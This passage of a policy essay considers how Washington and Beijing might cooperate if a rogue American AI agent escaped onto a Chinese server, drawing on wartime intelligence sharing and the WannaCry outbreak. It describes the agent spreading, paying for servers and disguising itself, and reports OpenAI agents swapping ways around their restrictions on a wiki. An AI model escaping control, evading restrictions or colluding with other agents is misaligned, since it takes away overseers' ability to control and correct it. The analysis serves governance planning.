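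After one day, Washington may know enough to send a warning over the AI incident channel, if someone is there to answer it. But the company might not have told Washington yet. New York's new law, for example, gives developers about 72 hours to report a serious incident. The warning should admit that the agent is American and list the addresses and hashes. Beijing can check those the same night, but it will take longer to believe that the escape was an accident.

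Washington might also be tempted to break into the Guizhou server and delete the copy on its own. Chinese defenders would then see American government hackers break in just after the rogue agent, which would look a lot like a planned attack. As in Syria, the two sides would need to tell each other what they were about to do and where. China would probably refuse to let the Americans in, but it could offer to switch off the server while they watched the agent's traffic stop.

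After a week, the most promising precedent is the wartime exchange with Moscow, in which officers shared information about German units but revealed little about their own side. American and Chinese specialists could swap lists of where the agent had appeared, how it paid for servers and how it disguised itself. Police could use their existing contacts to reach hosting firms in other countries. Later, the governments could review what had gone wrong, as Godek and Elmgren propose in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*. The paper uses the two militaries' regular talks on safety at sea as its example.

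The captured copy would be the hardest problem. China might promise to delete it but couldn't prove that no other copies remained. If Washington suspected that Chinese engineers were studying the model, it would probably stop explaining how the model worked, even if this made other copies harder to find. Beijing might then withhold reports of sightings until Washington relaxed its chip controls. This standoff could develop within days, even if the two governments were sharing a good deal about the agent's movements.

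### Slow threats and fast ones

An agent that spread slowly and openly would give the two governments the best chance to cooperate. If it spent a year draining bank accounts in both countries, each would have its own evidence and wouldn't have to rely on the other's word. They could begin with the exchanges that ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* recommends, which would require little of either government, and add more as each found the other's information accurate.

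Even a year might be too short to negotiate a new agreement, though. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's former national security adviser, recalls in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026) that the United States and China took more than a year to negotiate their 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons. He also warns that algorithms are harder to verify than missiles, which governments can count. A slow threat would also give the two countries time to blame each other and bargain, as they did during the pandemic.

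If the threat moved fast, rivals could only use channels they had already set up or publish a warning to everyone. Publishing has worked against ordinary malicious software. In May 2017 a program called WannaCry locked computers in about 150 countries, including many in British hospitals and Russia's interior ministry. It spread using a hacking tool stolen from the NSA. Within hours a British researcher had largely stopped it by registering a web address that the program checked before running, and specialists were soon discussing the fix in public. A rogue AI might read such a discussion and change its methods, so defenders would have more reason to keep their findings private, even though private channels between rivals are the most likely to fail.

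Sharing intelligence about a hidden threat would be even harder. According to Khalid, OpenAI's agents posted about 18,000 messages on an abandoned German software wiki in spring 2026, exchanging ways around their restrictions. Suppose American intelligence found agents doing the same on a server in China that it was secretly monitoring. If it warned China in enough detail to be believed, it would also reveal the monitoring. The United States would have good reason to keep watching and say nothing until the agents did damage that China could see for itself.
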